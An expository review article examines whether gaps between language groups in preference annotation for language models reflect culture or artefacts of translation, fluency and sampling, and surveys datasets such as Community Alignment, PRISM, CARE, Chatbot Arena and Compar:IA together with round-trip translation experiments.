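# Culture or language? Translation and language confounds in multilingual preference annotation

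## What could make two language groups rate the same model differently?

Preference annotation collects people's judgments of language models' answers to train or evaluate models. An annotator sees two or more candidate answers to a prompt such as "My friend wants to put her savings into a café and I think it will fail. What should I say to her?" One answer might advise telling her plainly that the plan is bad, and another might suggest asking questions until she sees the problem herself. The annotator picks one answer or scores each.

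*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual preference record as a prompt, the preferred answer and the dispreferred one. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a score predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use the records to compare models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer one model's answer to another's.

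A preference annotation records which response a person chose, but not why. This does little harm when one group reads one set of texts in one language. When a developer gives the task to people in Hindi, French and Portuguese and the groups disagree, the developer needs to know the reason. The groups may differ in culture, but they have also read different words, sometimes from a model that writes one language better than another.

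### Six causes of a gap

A language group is the set of annotators who do the task in one language, whether they come from one country or several. At least six things can make two such groups rate the same model differently.

Two language groups can rate the same model differently because they hold different values, which is the cause most cross-cultural studies set out to measure. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, and nothing about the language of the reply explains that preference.

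Translation quality can also affect ratings. Van de Vijver (1998), in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, repeats an example from educational testing in which pupils had to say where a bird with webbed feet most probably lives. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gave away the answer. A higher Swedish score on that item would not have shown that Swedish pupils knew more about birds. Similarly, a translation error in a candidate answer can remove the one caveat that made it the better answer.

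An accurate translation can also read badly. Fluency is how correct and natural a text sounds to a native reader, regardless of what it says. Translated text is often less fluent because of translationese, the wording and structure that mark a text as translated or as shaped by another language. A model that has seen little of a language can write it stiffly even when nothing is translated.

A model's answers may also be more accurate, complete and apt in one language than in another. If it gives sound tax advice in English but muddled advice in Hindi, Hindi-speaking annotators are right to rate it lower.

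The wording of the task can also differ between language groups, because annotators work from instructions, criteria and scale labels that someone has either translated or left in English. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" means informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A translator has to choose a word for it, and that word may lean towards one of these meanings. If it does, measurement invariance fails, which means that people with the same underlying attitude no longer give the same distribution of ratings in every group. Asking the same people twice will not reveal the failure, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" answers consistently.

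Finally, the two groups may differ in more than language. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, participants in India read the material in Hindi or English, and Indians who read comfortably in English may differ from those who don't in schooling, income and region. The firm that supplies the annotators can matter as much. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used one vendor for its multilingual data and another for the rest. The multilingual ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, which ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, while the remaining ratings peaked at "better" on either side. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, neither of which involves culture: the vendor for the non-multilingual data may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier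 and so separated the models less.

Psychologists who compare test scores across countries met most of these problems long ago. Van de Vijver classifies them by source. Construct bias means that the test measures different things in the two groups, as with "helpful". Method bias comes from the samples, the instrument or the way researchers administer it. Item bias affects a single question, as in the webbed feet example. Item bias is easier to detect because the faulty item stands out against the others. Method bias tends to shift most items in the same direction, which changes the group averages just as a real difference would. A model that writes stiff Hindi will do so in nearly every answer, so the effect on its ratings is hard to detect for the same reason.

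### Three ways to build a multilingual set

Which of these causes can enter depends a good deal on how a developer obtains the texts.

The first way is to write or collect prompts and answers in one language, nearly always English, and translate both. Zhang and colleagues used professional translators for their survey. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tests reward models rather than people, used machine translation for 23 languages, then removed prompts with several translation errors or with English-specific concepts that translate poorly. Every group judges the same content, and because each answer has a single source, differences in the model's competence across languages don't affect the ratings. But English speakers read an original while everyone else reads a translation, so any damage done in translation is confounded with language group. Removing the prompts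 that translate badly helps, though it may also remove the ones on which cultures differ most.

The second way is to translate only the prompts and let a model answer in each language. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 languages. One model answered in each language directly, while a second answered in English and had its answers machine-translated. A reward model ranked the translated answer as the worse of the pair in 91% of cases. This is weaker evidence against translation than it looks, because people did not do the ranking and the translated answers came from a model that works mainly in English, so the effect of the weaker model can't be separated from the effect of translation.

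Generating answers directly in each language avoids translationese, but the model may behave differently in each one. It may know less in one language, write it less well, or even take a different position. Zhang and colleagues found, using a model judge (a language model in place of a human rater), that some models shift towards more traditional responses in Hindi. Two groups with identical values could then rate the same model differently because they are judging different answers.

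*Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*, an older paper describing a system called Okapi, avoided part of this problem by having ChatGPT rank answers in English. It used ChatGPT to translate 158,000 English instructions into 26 languages, then translated the models' answers back into English for ranking. Translating the answers back hid clumsy wording in the original language from ChatGPT, along with other problems a native reader would have noticed.

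The third way uses native-authored prompts, which were originally written in the language annotators see, and generates the answers in that language. *IndoPref* (2025) presents a set written by fluent Indonesian speakers, on the grounds that translated prompts may be less natural and less locally relevant. Wang and colleagues took prompts in 13 languages that ChatGPT users had volunteered. Such sets probably give the best picture of what speakers of a language want from a model, but they are the worst for comparing groups because the groups have no prompts in common. If one language's users ask about homework and another's ask about family quarrels, their annotators' ratings will differ even if their values don't.

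| Way of building the set | What the groups share | Causes it lets in besides values |
|---|---|---|
| Translate prompts and answers | Content of prompts and answers | Translation quality; loss of fluency in translated text |
| Translate prompts, generate answers in each language | Content of prompts | Translation quality of the prompts; the model's fluency and competence in each language |
| Collect native-authored prompts, generate answers in each language | Only the task | The model's fluency and competence in each language; different topics and difficulty |

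Task wording and annotator recruitment can create a gap in ratings under all three approaches in the table, and none of the three is best overall. Van de Vijver describes a similar trade-off for psychological tests. A literal translation is cheap and allows scores to be compared directly, provided there is no bias. A new test built for the local culture suits that culture best but rules out direct comparison. He adds that researchers often assume there is no bias but seldom demonstrate it.

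### What counts as a cultural difference

A cultural difference here means the gap in ratings that would remain if both groups judged equivalent texts through an equivalent task. Anything else that varies with culture and can be mistaken for it is a confound.

The weak point of that definition is the word "equivalent". Johnson (1998), in *Approaches to Equivalence in Cross-Cultural and Cross-National Survey Research*, found more than 50 terms for kinds of equivalence in the literature and no agreement on how to establish it. He groups them into two families. Interpretive equivalence concerns whether people in both cultures understand an idea in the same way. Procedural equivalence concerns measures and methods, such as whether both groups got the same wording, scale and conditions. A study can have procedural equivalence without interpretive equivalence if both groups get identical wording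 but understand it differently.

Under the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, a good translation should keep the content similar and present the same stimulus. Translators of candidate answers find that these goals conflict in almost every sentence. For example, French has no neutral counterpart to the English "you", so the translator must choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, and either choice makes the answer warmer or more distant than the English one. If the translator picks the form French readers expect from a polite machine, the answer has roughly the same effect as the original. But a cultural comparison might be meant to measure how formal people want a machine to be, and the translator has already adjusted for that.

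Johnson cites one group of political scientists who consider complete equivalence a hypothetical that no study will reach, and another writer who asks only for "credible" equivalence. The second standard is the usable one, but under it a claim of cultural difference is only as strong as the particular equivalence researchers can show, whether of content, effect or procedure.

### A model of a single choice

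A little algebra makes it easier to see how a confound does its work. Gureja and colleagues note that one common kind of reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each option a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice. For the present problem one can split that difference into three parts:

P(A over B) = σ(w_v·Δvalue + w_f·Δfluency + w_c·Δcompetence)

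P(A over B) is the probability that a member of the group prefers answer A to answer B. Each Δ is A's score minus B's: Δvalue is how much better A fits what the group cares about, Δfluency is how much more natural A sounds, and Δcompetence is how much more accurate, complete and appropriate A is. The weights w_v, w_f and w_c are how much importance the group gives to each difference. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50%. The sum is the log-odds of preferring A, ln(P/(1 − P)).

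In the café example, with invented numbers, answer A is frank, answer B is tactful, and the two language groups hold exactly the same values. In the first language, both answers read well and are equally competent, and 60% of annotators prefer the frank one. The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, all from the value term. In the second language, the tactful answer still reads well but the frank one is clumsy, which subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds. The result is −0.195, and σ(−0.195) is about 0.45, so a majority of the second group prefers the tactful answer even though both groups have the same values.

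Recruiting more annotators does not help identify the cause of the gap. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 2 percentage points, so any significance test will detect a gap of 15. But the gap has nothing to do with frankness, and a larger sample would only make the developer surer of the wrong explanation. One percentage per group cannot distinguish an awkwardly worded answer from a difference in values, because the same 45% would appear if the frank answer read perfectly well and the second group's value term were −0.195.

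Clumsy wording can also hide a real difference in values. Suppose the second group likes frankness a good deal more than the first, with a value term of 1.005, so that 73% of them would prefer the frank answer if it read well. Subtracting the same 0.6 for clumsiness lowers that share to 60%, identical to the first group's.

Bad translation shifts the choice between two answers only if it makes one clumsier than the other. If both are equally clumsy, Δfluency is zero. When annotators score each answer separately, however, clumsiness can lower every score in the language. The same fluency penalty also matters most where opinion is closely divided. A penalty of 0.6 reduces a 90% preference to 83%, which is still a large majority, but it can easily flip the result on contested prompts, which tend to be the ones about values.

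Ratings also depend on which answers annotators are offered. When both candidate answers express much the same values, Δvalue is close to zero and annotators can only choose on fluency and competence. This is common. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 models in the usual way and found, again with a model judge, that on average only 15% of the sets contained even one answer leaning towards traditional values. If language groups rate the answers in sets like these differently, the difference is unlikely to be about tradition, whatever the groups believe.

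Task wording and recruitment have no term of their own in the formula and act mostly through the weights. Asking annotators which answer is "better written" raises w_f, and hiring professional translators in one country and students in another raises it in the first. A weight can also differ for cultural reasons, since one group may care more about polished prose. Under the definition above, that is a cultural difference because it would remain if both groups rated equivalent texts. It is still different from a preference for frankness, and a developer who confuses the two will train the wrong behaviour.

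### Two opposite errors

In the café example, the developer is likely to mistake an artefact for a group's values. The developer sees the 45%, concludes that speakers of the second language prefer tact, and trains the model to be less frank with them. Those users wanted frankness as much as anyone, but they now get evasive answers, and the clumsy sentence that caused the problem is still there. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of current RLHF practice makes the same mistake, modelling "elicitation artifacts as human values". Their evidence comes from inconsistent annotators, not from translation. In two existing datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, which shows that a measurement fault can overturn majorities in this sort of data.

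The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real difference as an artefact. Ordinary data cleaning tends to do this. Wang and colleagues discarded items on which even the three closest annotations were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator had missed something. This filter works within each language group, so it does not directly remove differences between groups, but it may well discard the prompts on which values matter.

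*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a similar suspicion into training. Its method gives a minority group's preference less weight the more strongly a global reward model favours the answer that the group's annotators rejected. The argument is that any annotation is either a genuine cultural preference or an error, and that error becomes the likelier explanation as the disagreement grows. That follows only if genuine cultural disagreements are mostly mild, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In the café example, a global model that has learned from the first group gives the frank answer 60%, so the second group's spurious taste for tact is a small divergence and loses little weight. The same rule would mark down a genuine preference as probable noise if a group really did reject, by nine to one, an answer the global model strongly favours.

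## What do the existing multilingual preference datasets let us compare?

Separating the effect of values from the effect of language requires one of two comparisons. People from different countries can judge the same text in the same language, which rules out the text as the cause of any difference in their judgments. Alternatively, people from one country can judge the same content in different languages, which rules out country as the cause. Public datasets contain surprisingly little data for either comparison, because most tie each language to one population or let each annotator write their own prompts.

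The main exception is Community Alignment, a project by Zhang and colleagues at Meta that produced a survey and a separate dataset for training models. The two differ in their participants and in how the answers were produced, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

### The same four answers in five countries

For the survey, the polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60 and picked one of four short answers to each. The prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" or "Help me talk to my mom."

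Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all the answers in English. In each set of four, one answer was the model's default reply. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model for different perspectives on a value dimension, then picked by hand one answer for each end of the dimension and one balanced answer. In 70% of the sets, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

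Professional translators put the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, leaving out a few that would not transfer, such as one about the SAT, an American college admission test. In India, half the participants chose to read in Hindi and half in English.

Zhang and colleagues scored choices along two dimensions, from traditional (0) to secular-rational (1) and from survival (0) to self-expression (1), with 0.5 for a balanced answer. They then averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, the averages peaked near the middle, with a substantial share of people towards each corner. The countries looked much alike, and the two dimensions did not explain variation between them on these prompts.

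Some of the spread within countries is probably noise. Each participant saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if the prompts divided evenly. The main analysis drops every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time, so an American's score on each dimension is based on about three choices. People choosing at random among the other three answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plots therefore can't show how many people have a stable preference for traditional or secular answers. The country averages are much less noisy because thousands of people contribute to each, although random choosing would pull them towards the middle and make the countries look more alike.

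The default answer matters more for the comparison between countries. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. It mostly leaned towards self-expression, so dropping it removes many self-expression choices, more from the American data than from the Indian. If the remaining choices averaged 0.5 in both countries and every default answer counted as 1, putting the default answers back would raise the American average on that dimension to roughly 0.81 and the Indian to roughly 0.68. Zhang and colleagues left the default answer out because it gave many sets two self-expression answers and only one survival answer. But their finding of no difference between countries depends on how one treats the default answer.

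The reason Indians chose the default answer less often is unclear. Careless choosing alone seems unlikely to explain it. Random choices among four options would land on the default 25% of the time, so if Indians shared the Americans' tastes, about 72% of their choices would have to be random to bring 61% down to 35%. Poor translation into Hindi can't easily explain the whole gap either. If the half who read Hindi chose the default only 25% of the time, the half who read English must have chosen it about 45% of the time for the average to be 35%. That is still 16 points below the Americans, who read the same English text. A good part of the gap therefore exists among Indians reading English, unless Hindi readers actively avoided the default. Even that part may not reflect a difference in values, since someone who prefers to take a survey in English may read it less easily than an American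 does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride, whereas their survey covers travel and wedding toasts. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) partly support this explanation in *PLURAL*. They trained a simple classifier on answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, from 500 people in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified a person's country 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. Answers to direct questions about values evidently differ between countries, though only two of those five were in the Meta survey. The respondents also answered translated questionnaires, so the classifier may have learned differences between the translations as well.

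In the second half of the survey, 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o placed each answer on the two dimensions. By its ratings, nearly all the models gave secular-rational and self-expression answers in English, and these matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese varied slightly more. In Hindi, some models moved towards both traditional and survival values.

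Zhang and colleagues illustrate the shift by asking Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. In English it wrote a titled passage about civic engagement and inclusivity, while in Hindi it gave a numbered list of benefits such as free access and saved time. The difference could be a move towards survival values or simply weaker writing, since the user had asked for an introduction. The judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English, at 80% on one dimension and 88% on the other, but the test used hand-picked, professionally translated answers. It may be less accurate on the awkward Hindi that a small model writes itself.

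### Shared prompts in the released dataset

The Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Annotators chose among four answers, then continued the conversation for up to three more turns. They also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, which gives some evidence of whether style or substance determined the choice.

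Annotators began with prompts that the researchers supplied and then moved on to their own. Only the first turn of the supplied prompts allows a comparison on common content, because annotators wrote every later message themselves. Llama-3.3-70B drafted 1,146 supplied prompts in English, and professional translators put them into the other four languages. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. Since there were only 1,146 original texts, this figure must count language versions, or different sets of answers to one prompt, separately. The ten annotators who judged a prompt may therefore all come from one language group, so a researcher who wants to compare groups has to match the versions first.

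It is less clear whether the groups share the same candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues describe translating only the prompts and state that Llama-3.3-70B generated answers "for all prompts". This probably means that the model answered each version of a prompt in that version's language, though they do not say so explicitly. If so, the groups share the questions but not the answers.

In the first turn, the model wrote three answers at once under an instruction to "represent diverse values", and its default reply served as the fourth. This helps avoid candidate answers that all express the same outlook, but the answers may not vary in the same way in every language. The English set might contain a religious answer where the Hindi set contains one about duty to parents, and annotators can only choose from the answers they are shown.

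The shared prompts also avoid the subjects on which countries are most likely to disagree. The instruction for drafting them excluded politics, human rights and health, among other topics. Annotators writing their own prompts were instead advised to raise something that mattered to them or represented their values, such as religion, family or politics. The value-laden prompts are therefore mostly ones that only one person judged.

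India is again the only country with two languages, but here the organisers assigned each annotator to Hindi or English, based on proficiency, rather than letting them choose. In the other countries, they confirmed that annotators were native speakers of the country's language. All annotators read instructions and wrote explanations in English, and the vendor screened applicants for some knowledge of English. Using the same English instructions for everyone rules out differences caused by translating them. It also limits groups such as the Italian and Hindi ones to people who can work in English, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their preferences may not represent places where nobody speaks English.

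The samples also differ in gender and age. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35, compared with 55% and 42% in the United States. To reduce such differences, the release includes balanced subsets for each country, 2,215 people in all, matched on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also tried to balance education but could not, partly because of the English requirement. About 15% of the Indian annotators had no schooling beyond secondary level.

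*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in preference data, repeated its analysis on only the dataset's comparisons whose assigned language was English (28.7% of those it had graded) and reached the same conclusion. This holds language constant but groups Americans with the Indians who were assigned English. Comparing those two groups with each other is more useful, because they share a language but differ in country.

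### Many countries in one language

PRISM, an earlier dataset built around conversations on values and controversial subjects, holds language nearly constant. Its 1,500 participants made 27,172 comparisons, 99% of them in English. A difference in preferences between its Mexican and British participants, for example, can't come from translation, but it could still come from the effort of reading a second language.

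PRISM spans 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the United States and Britain contribute over 40% of the participants, which leaves an average of about 12 people for each of the other countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, and only one person annotated each prompt, so a difference in preferences between two countries may come from the topics their participants chose.

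PRISM's answers came from 21 models but expressed similar values. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a model judge relabel PRISM's comparisons to favour the more traditional answer, then training a small Llama model on the new labels. The trained model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, according to the same judge. When the training answers instead came from a single model that wrote them to be diverse, for the same prompts, the trained model won 81%. If a judge that always favours tradition can barely pass that preference to a model through PRISM's answers, a human group with a milder preference has little chance of doing so.

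Agarwal and colleagues make a related complaint that both PRISM and Community Alignment record preferences between generic assistant answers without isolating the values behind them. Their own dataset starts from the Integrated Values Survey. Language models turn each respondent's survey answers into a scenario with a preferred and a dispreferred reply, all in English to avoid differences in wording between languages. These preferences are synthetic, and no respondent saw the replies, so the dataset can't show how people would have judged them.

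### Native questions and small panels

Two other datasets start from what speakers of each language write. One is OpenAssistant, a collection of chatbot-style conversations that people wrote and rated. Because people wrote the replies, the contributors' skill affects the ratings, but a model's weakness in a language does not. Zhang and colleagues describe the dataset as mostly English and Spanish. Both languages are spoken in many countries, so a difference between the two language groups would not point to a particular culture.

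*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with about 31,700 answers. Native speakers wrote all the questions except 171 that the researchers translated from English by hand. Most came from existing collections, and native speakers who had lived abroad added 646 more, drawing on online posts about culture shock. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10.

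The raters judged how culturally appropriate an answer was, not which answer they liked. One question is whether it is acceptable in Japan to take food that someone passes with chopsticks. It isn't, so a Japanese annotator who marks down an answer that recommends it is correcting a mistake. This may be why the raters agreed more closely than a panel divided over values would be likely to. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) ranged from 0.84 for the Chinese ratings to 0.92 for the Japanese.

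The panels were also tiny, with two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters, plus nine people who checked a sample. Two people are enough to settle what a proverb means, but not to represent the preferences of Arabic speakers. And since the three languages have different questions, their average ratings are not comparable. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 7.28 on the Chinese questions and 3.78 on the Japanese ones. A model judge, GPT-4o, gave those scores, but human ratings would also leave it unclear whether the model knew less about Japan or the Japanese questions were harder.

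### Votes from the public

The largest collections come from arenas, websites where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Chatbot Arena is the best known. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses three of its public releases. The first is a log of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast from April 2023 to August 2024. The second has about 106,000 votes from the summer of 2024. The third has 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, cast from April to July 2025. The second and third releases include the text of the answers.

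In January 2024, 77% of Chatbot Arena's data was in English. French makes up 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS Chat-1M, a comparable open collection, according to *compar:IA* (2026), the dataset paper for an arena of the same name that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed the arena's July 2026 release in *What Wins a Vote?*. After they removed ties, it held 137,293 French-language votes, enough to rank 116 models. *compar:IA* also announces an expansion to other countries, starting with Denmark.

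Differences between the French ranking and the mostly English one do not necessarily reflect French taste, because the two arenas have different prompts and voters, and many people outside France also speak French. Zilinskas and colleagues also could not group votes by user, so they can't tell how much a few frequent visitors affect the result.

Win rates also depend on which models are paired. Arenas score models with the Bradley–Terry formula, but Bakshi and colleagues found that it underestimates how often the better of two versions of the same model wins. The log-odds of the better version winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted, so a predicted 70% became 76%. A model paired mostly with other versions of itself in one arena and with unrelated models in another can have different win rates in the two, even if the voters are identical. Compar:IA pairs models at random for 72%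 of its decisive votes. Visitors choose the pair for another 19%, and the site deliberately pairs a large model with a small one for 8%.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | How the answers were made | Who rated | Same content across languages? | Can country and language be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment survey | Researchers, in English | Llama wrote them in English; researchers picked them; professionals translated them | 15,000 people in national samples | Yes, in translation | Only in India, where people chose their language |
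| Community Alignment dataset | Llama, with professional translation; annotators wrote the rest | Llama, probably in each language | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Supplied prompts yes, answers probably not | Only in India, with language assigned by proficiency |
| PRISM | Participants | 21 models | 1,500 participants from 75 countries | No, and nearly all of it is English | Country varies, language hardly does |
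| OpenAssistant | Contributors | Contributors wrote them | Contributors | No | No, the main languages each span many countries |
| CARE | Mostly native speakers | Nine models | Nine native speakers, with nine more as a check | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | Two unnamed models | The same visitors | No | No, anyone can vote from anywhere |
| Compar:IA | Visitors | Two unnamed models | The same visitors | The votes analysed are all French | No |

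### Two gaps and their rival explanations

Suppose an analyst finds that, on the shared prompts, Hindi annotators in the Community Alignment dataset choose traditional answers more often than American annotators do. The Hindi group may value tradition more, but Llama may also have written better traditional answers than secular ones in Hindi, or more of them. The groups also differ in age and gender unless the analyst uses the balanced subsets, which don't control for education. The analyst can rule out translated instructions as a cause, since everyone read them in English.

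The Indians assigned to English can be compared with Americans on the same English text. If they also choose traditional answers more often than Americans do, then Llama's Hindi can't fully explain the gap. If they choose as Americans do, the gap could have come from the Hindi text, or Indians whose English is better than their Hindi may have values closer to American ones. Those two explanations can't be separated when annotators are assigned by proficiency, but could have been if bilingual annotators had been assigned to a language at random.

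Three models from the French company Mistral ranked second, third and ninth on Compar:IA. If they ranked lower in a mostly English arena, there would be several possible explanations. French voters might prefer the manner of a French model, the models may write better French or know more about France, or French visitors may ask about things that these models handle well. National loyalty is an unlikely reason, because the site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

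Formatting is another possible explanation, and Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for it by adding terms for bold text, headings, lists, emoji and code blocks to the Bradley–Terry formula. With formatting held equal, the three Mistral models fell to 15th, 24th and 33rd. Much of their high standing is therefore associated with heavy formatting, which has no obvious connection with France. The adjustment doesn't prove that voters were rewarding the formatting itself, since a model that formats heavily may also give fuller answers. Comparison with outside benchmarks also didn't show that the adjusted rankings measure ability more accurately.

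The French might still care about formatting more than English speakers do, which would be a cultural difference of a sort. In the French data, a difference of one standard deviation in bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning. Chatbot Arena has published a similar analysis, but Zilinskas and colleagues caution that the figures are not comparable because the two studies scaled the differences between answers differently. Fitting one formula to the data from both arenas would fix the scaling, and the 2025 Chatbot Arena release includes the answers needed to do it. But the comparison would still be between voters who asked different questions of different models.

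## Does translating the prompts and answers change which answer wins?

Giving every language group the same prompts in translation avoids the problem in arenas, where different groups ask different questions, but only if the translations preserve each prompt's meaning. Translating the answers as well can change them too.

### Three failures of translation

A mistranslated prompt changes the question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the French version of an English exam, where "Wrong", meaning morally wrong, became "Faux", which means factually false. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time.

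The effect of a mistranslated prompt on preference annotation depends on where the answers come from. If a model answers the mistranslated prompt, both candidate answers address a question that the English-speaking group never saw. If the answers are also translated from English, they address the original question and may seem off topic to an annotator who has read the mistranslated one. The answer that better fits the mistranslated question then has an advantage it did not have in English.

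A mistranslated answer changes what the annotator judges. In the café example, suppose one answer suggests advising the friend to table her plan, which in American English means to put it off. A translator who knows only the British sense will write that she should put the plan forward, and annotators may then reject the answer for advice the model never gave.

Even a correctly translated prompt can refer to something unfamiliar to the reader. For example, American companies give away koozies, foam sleeves that keep a drink can cold. A prompt asking for a slogan to print on koozies can be translated into Hindi without error, but most Hindi speakers will never have seen one. They have little basis for judging which slogan is more apt, so they will probably choose based on length, tone or polish.

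### A round trip through another language

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that translation affects win rates. The researchers took 250 native-authored prompts in each of five languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish. They translated the English prompts into Portuguese and back, and the others into English and back. Each prompt ended up in its original language, but with any distortions from translation.

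Four systems translated the prompts: Google Translate, the open translation model NLLB, and two general language models from Cohere, Aya Expanse 32B and Command A. Two smaller models, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, then answered both the original and the translated prompts. Another model, GPT-4o, picked the better answer each time, so the results do not measure human preferences.

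The table shows Kreutzer and colleagues' figures for the share of comparisons that Aya Expanse 8B won minus the share that Gemma won. A positive number means Aya Expanse won more often.

| Prompts | Arabic | Chinese | English | Portuguese | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Google Translate | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
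| Command A | 0.74 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| NLLB | 0.68 | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Kreutzer and colleagues describe the effect as a rise in the average win-rate difference from 0.18 to 0.32. Without ties, that would mean Aya Expanse 8B winning 66% of comparisons instead of 59%. But 0.32 is the largest result among the four translators, and their average is about 0.25.

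Some of the change is due to chance, because the models generated new answers to the translated prompts with some randomness. With 250 prompts in each of five languages, the standard error of a change in the average is at most about 0.04. The rise of 0.14 with Aya Expanse 32B is well above that, and the rise of 0.08 with NLLB is about twice that. The rises with Google Translate and Command A are small enough to be noise.

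In Chinese, the winner depended on which system translated the prompts. Gemma was ahead of Aya Expanse 8B on the original prompts and after round-trip translation by Google Translate or Command A, but Aya Expanse 8B was ahead after round-trip translation by NLLB or Aya Expanse 32B. Those last two systems also scored lowest on an automatic measure of Chinese translation quality, which suggests that bad translation caused the reversal. Kreutzer and colleagues mark Gemma's original lead of 0.21 as not significant, but a gap of that size on 250 prompts is more than three standard errors from zero, so the reversal is probably real.

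The Turkish results fit that explanation less well. Aya Expanse 8B gained between 0.11 and 0.14 with every translator, although Google Translate's Turkish scored clearly higher than NLLB's. Even a good translation may alter a prompt enough to affect the result, or the original Turkish prompts may have happened to suit Gemma.

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya Expanse 8B gained because it was trained on text with translation artefacts and so handled them better. This is plausible, since developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated prompts, as Dang and colleagues did. If so, translating the prompts would favour models that tolerate bad prompts, an ability that matters less to people who write their own. However, the experiment did not compare versions of one model trained with and without translated text, so it did not test this explanation.

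The gain may also depend on which system did the translating. Translations by Aya Expanse 32B, the bigger version of the model that gained, produced the largest rise, and a model may answer better when the prompt's wording resembles its own. However, translations by Command A, which comes from the same company, made little difference. Aya Expanse 32B also strayed further from the original Arabic than the other translators. In early trials, it often answered a prompt instead of translating it, until Kreutzer and colleagues told it to return only the translation. If it still occasionally answered prompts, some of its "translated" prompts were no longer the same request.

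People might react to a garbled prompt differently from GPT-4o. They may guess what the writer meant, or give up and call the answers a tie. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices with those of Chatbot Arena voters, using 200 pairs of answers in each of 18 languages, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged only 0.28. The translation experiment also translated only the prompts, and it translated each one twice, whereas a typical dataset contains text translated once. It shows that prompt translation can change a win rate, but its figures are a poor guide to how much human win rates would change.

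### Translation errors and test scores

The French and Danish mistranslations come from EU20, a collection of English benchmarks translated into 20 European languages by the translation service DeepL. Thellmann and colleagues used it to study how much accuracy models lose on items with translation errors. The items are test questions with a correct answer, so the study provides no direct evidence about preference.

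The English originals also contain faults, which could lower accuracy in every language. One science question has "terrestrial plants" where its author must have meant "planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake. Thellmann and colleagues therefore had one language model mark faults in the English text, while four models separately marked errors in the translations. They then used a regression on 651 translated items to predict whether each of eight language models would answer correctly. The regression controlled for faults in the English, whether the same model had solved the English version, and the language, benchmark and model.

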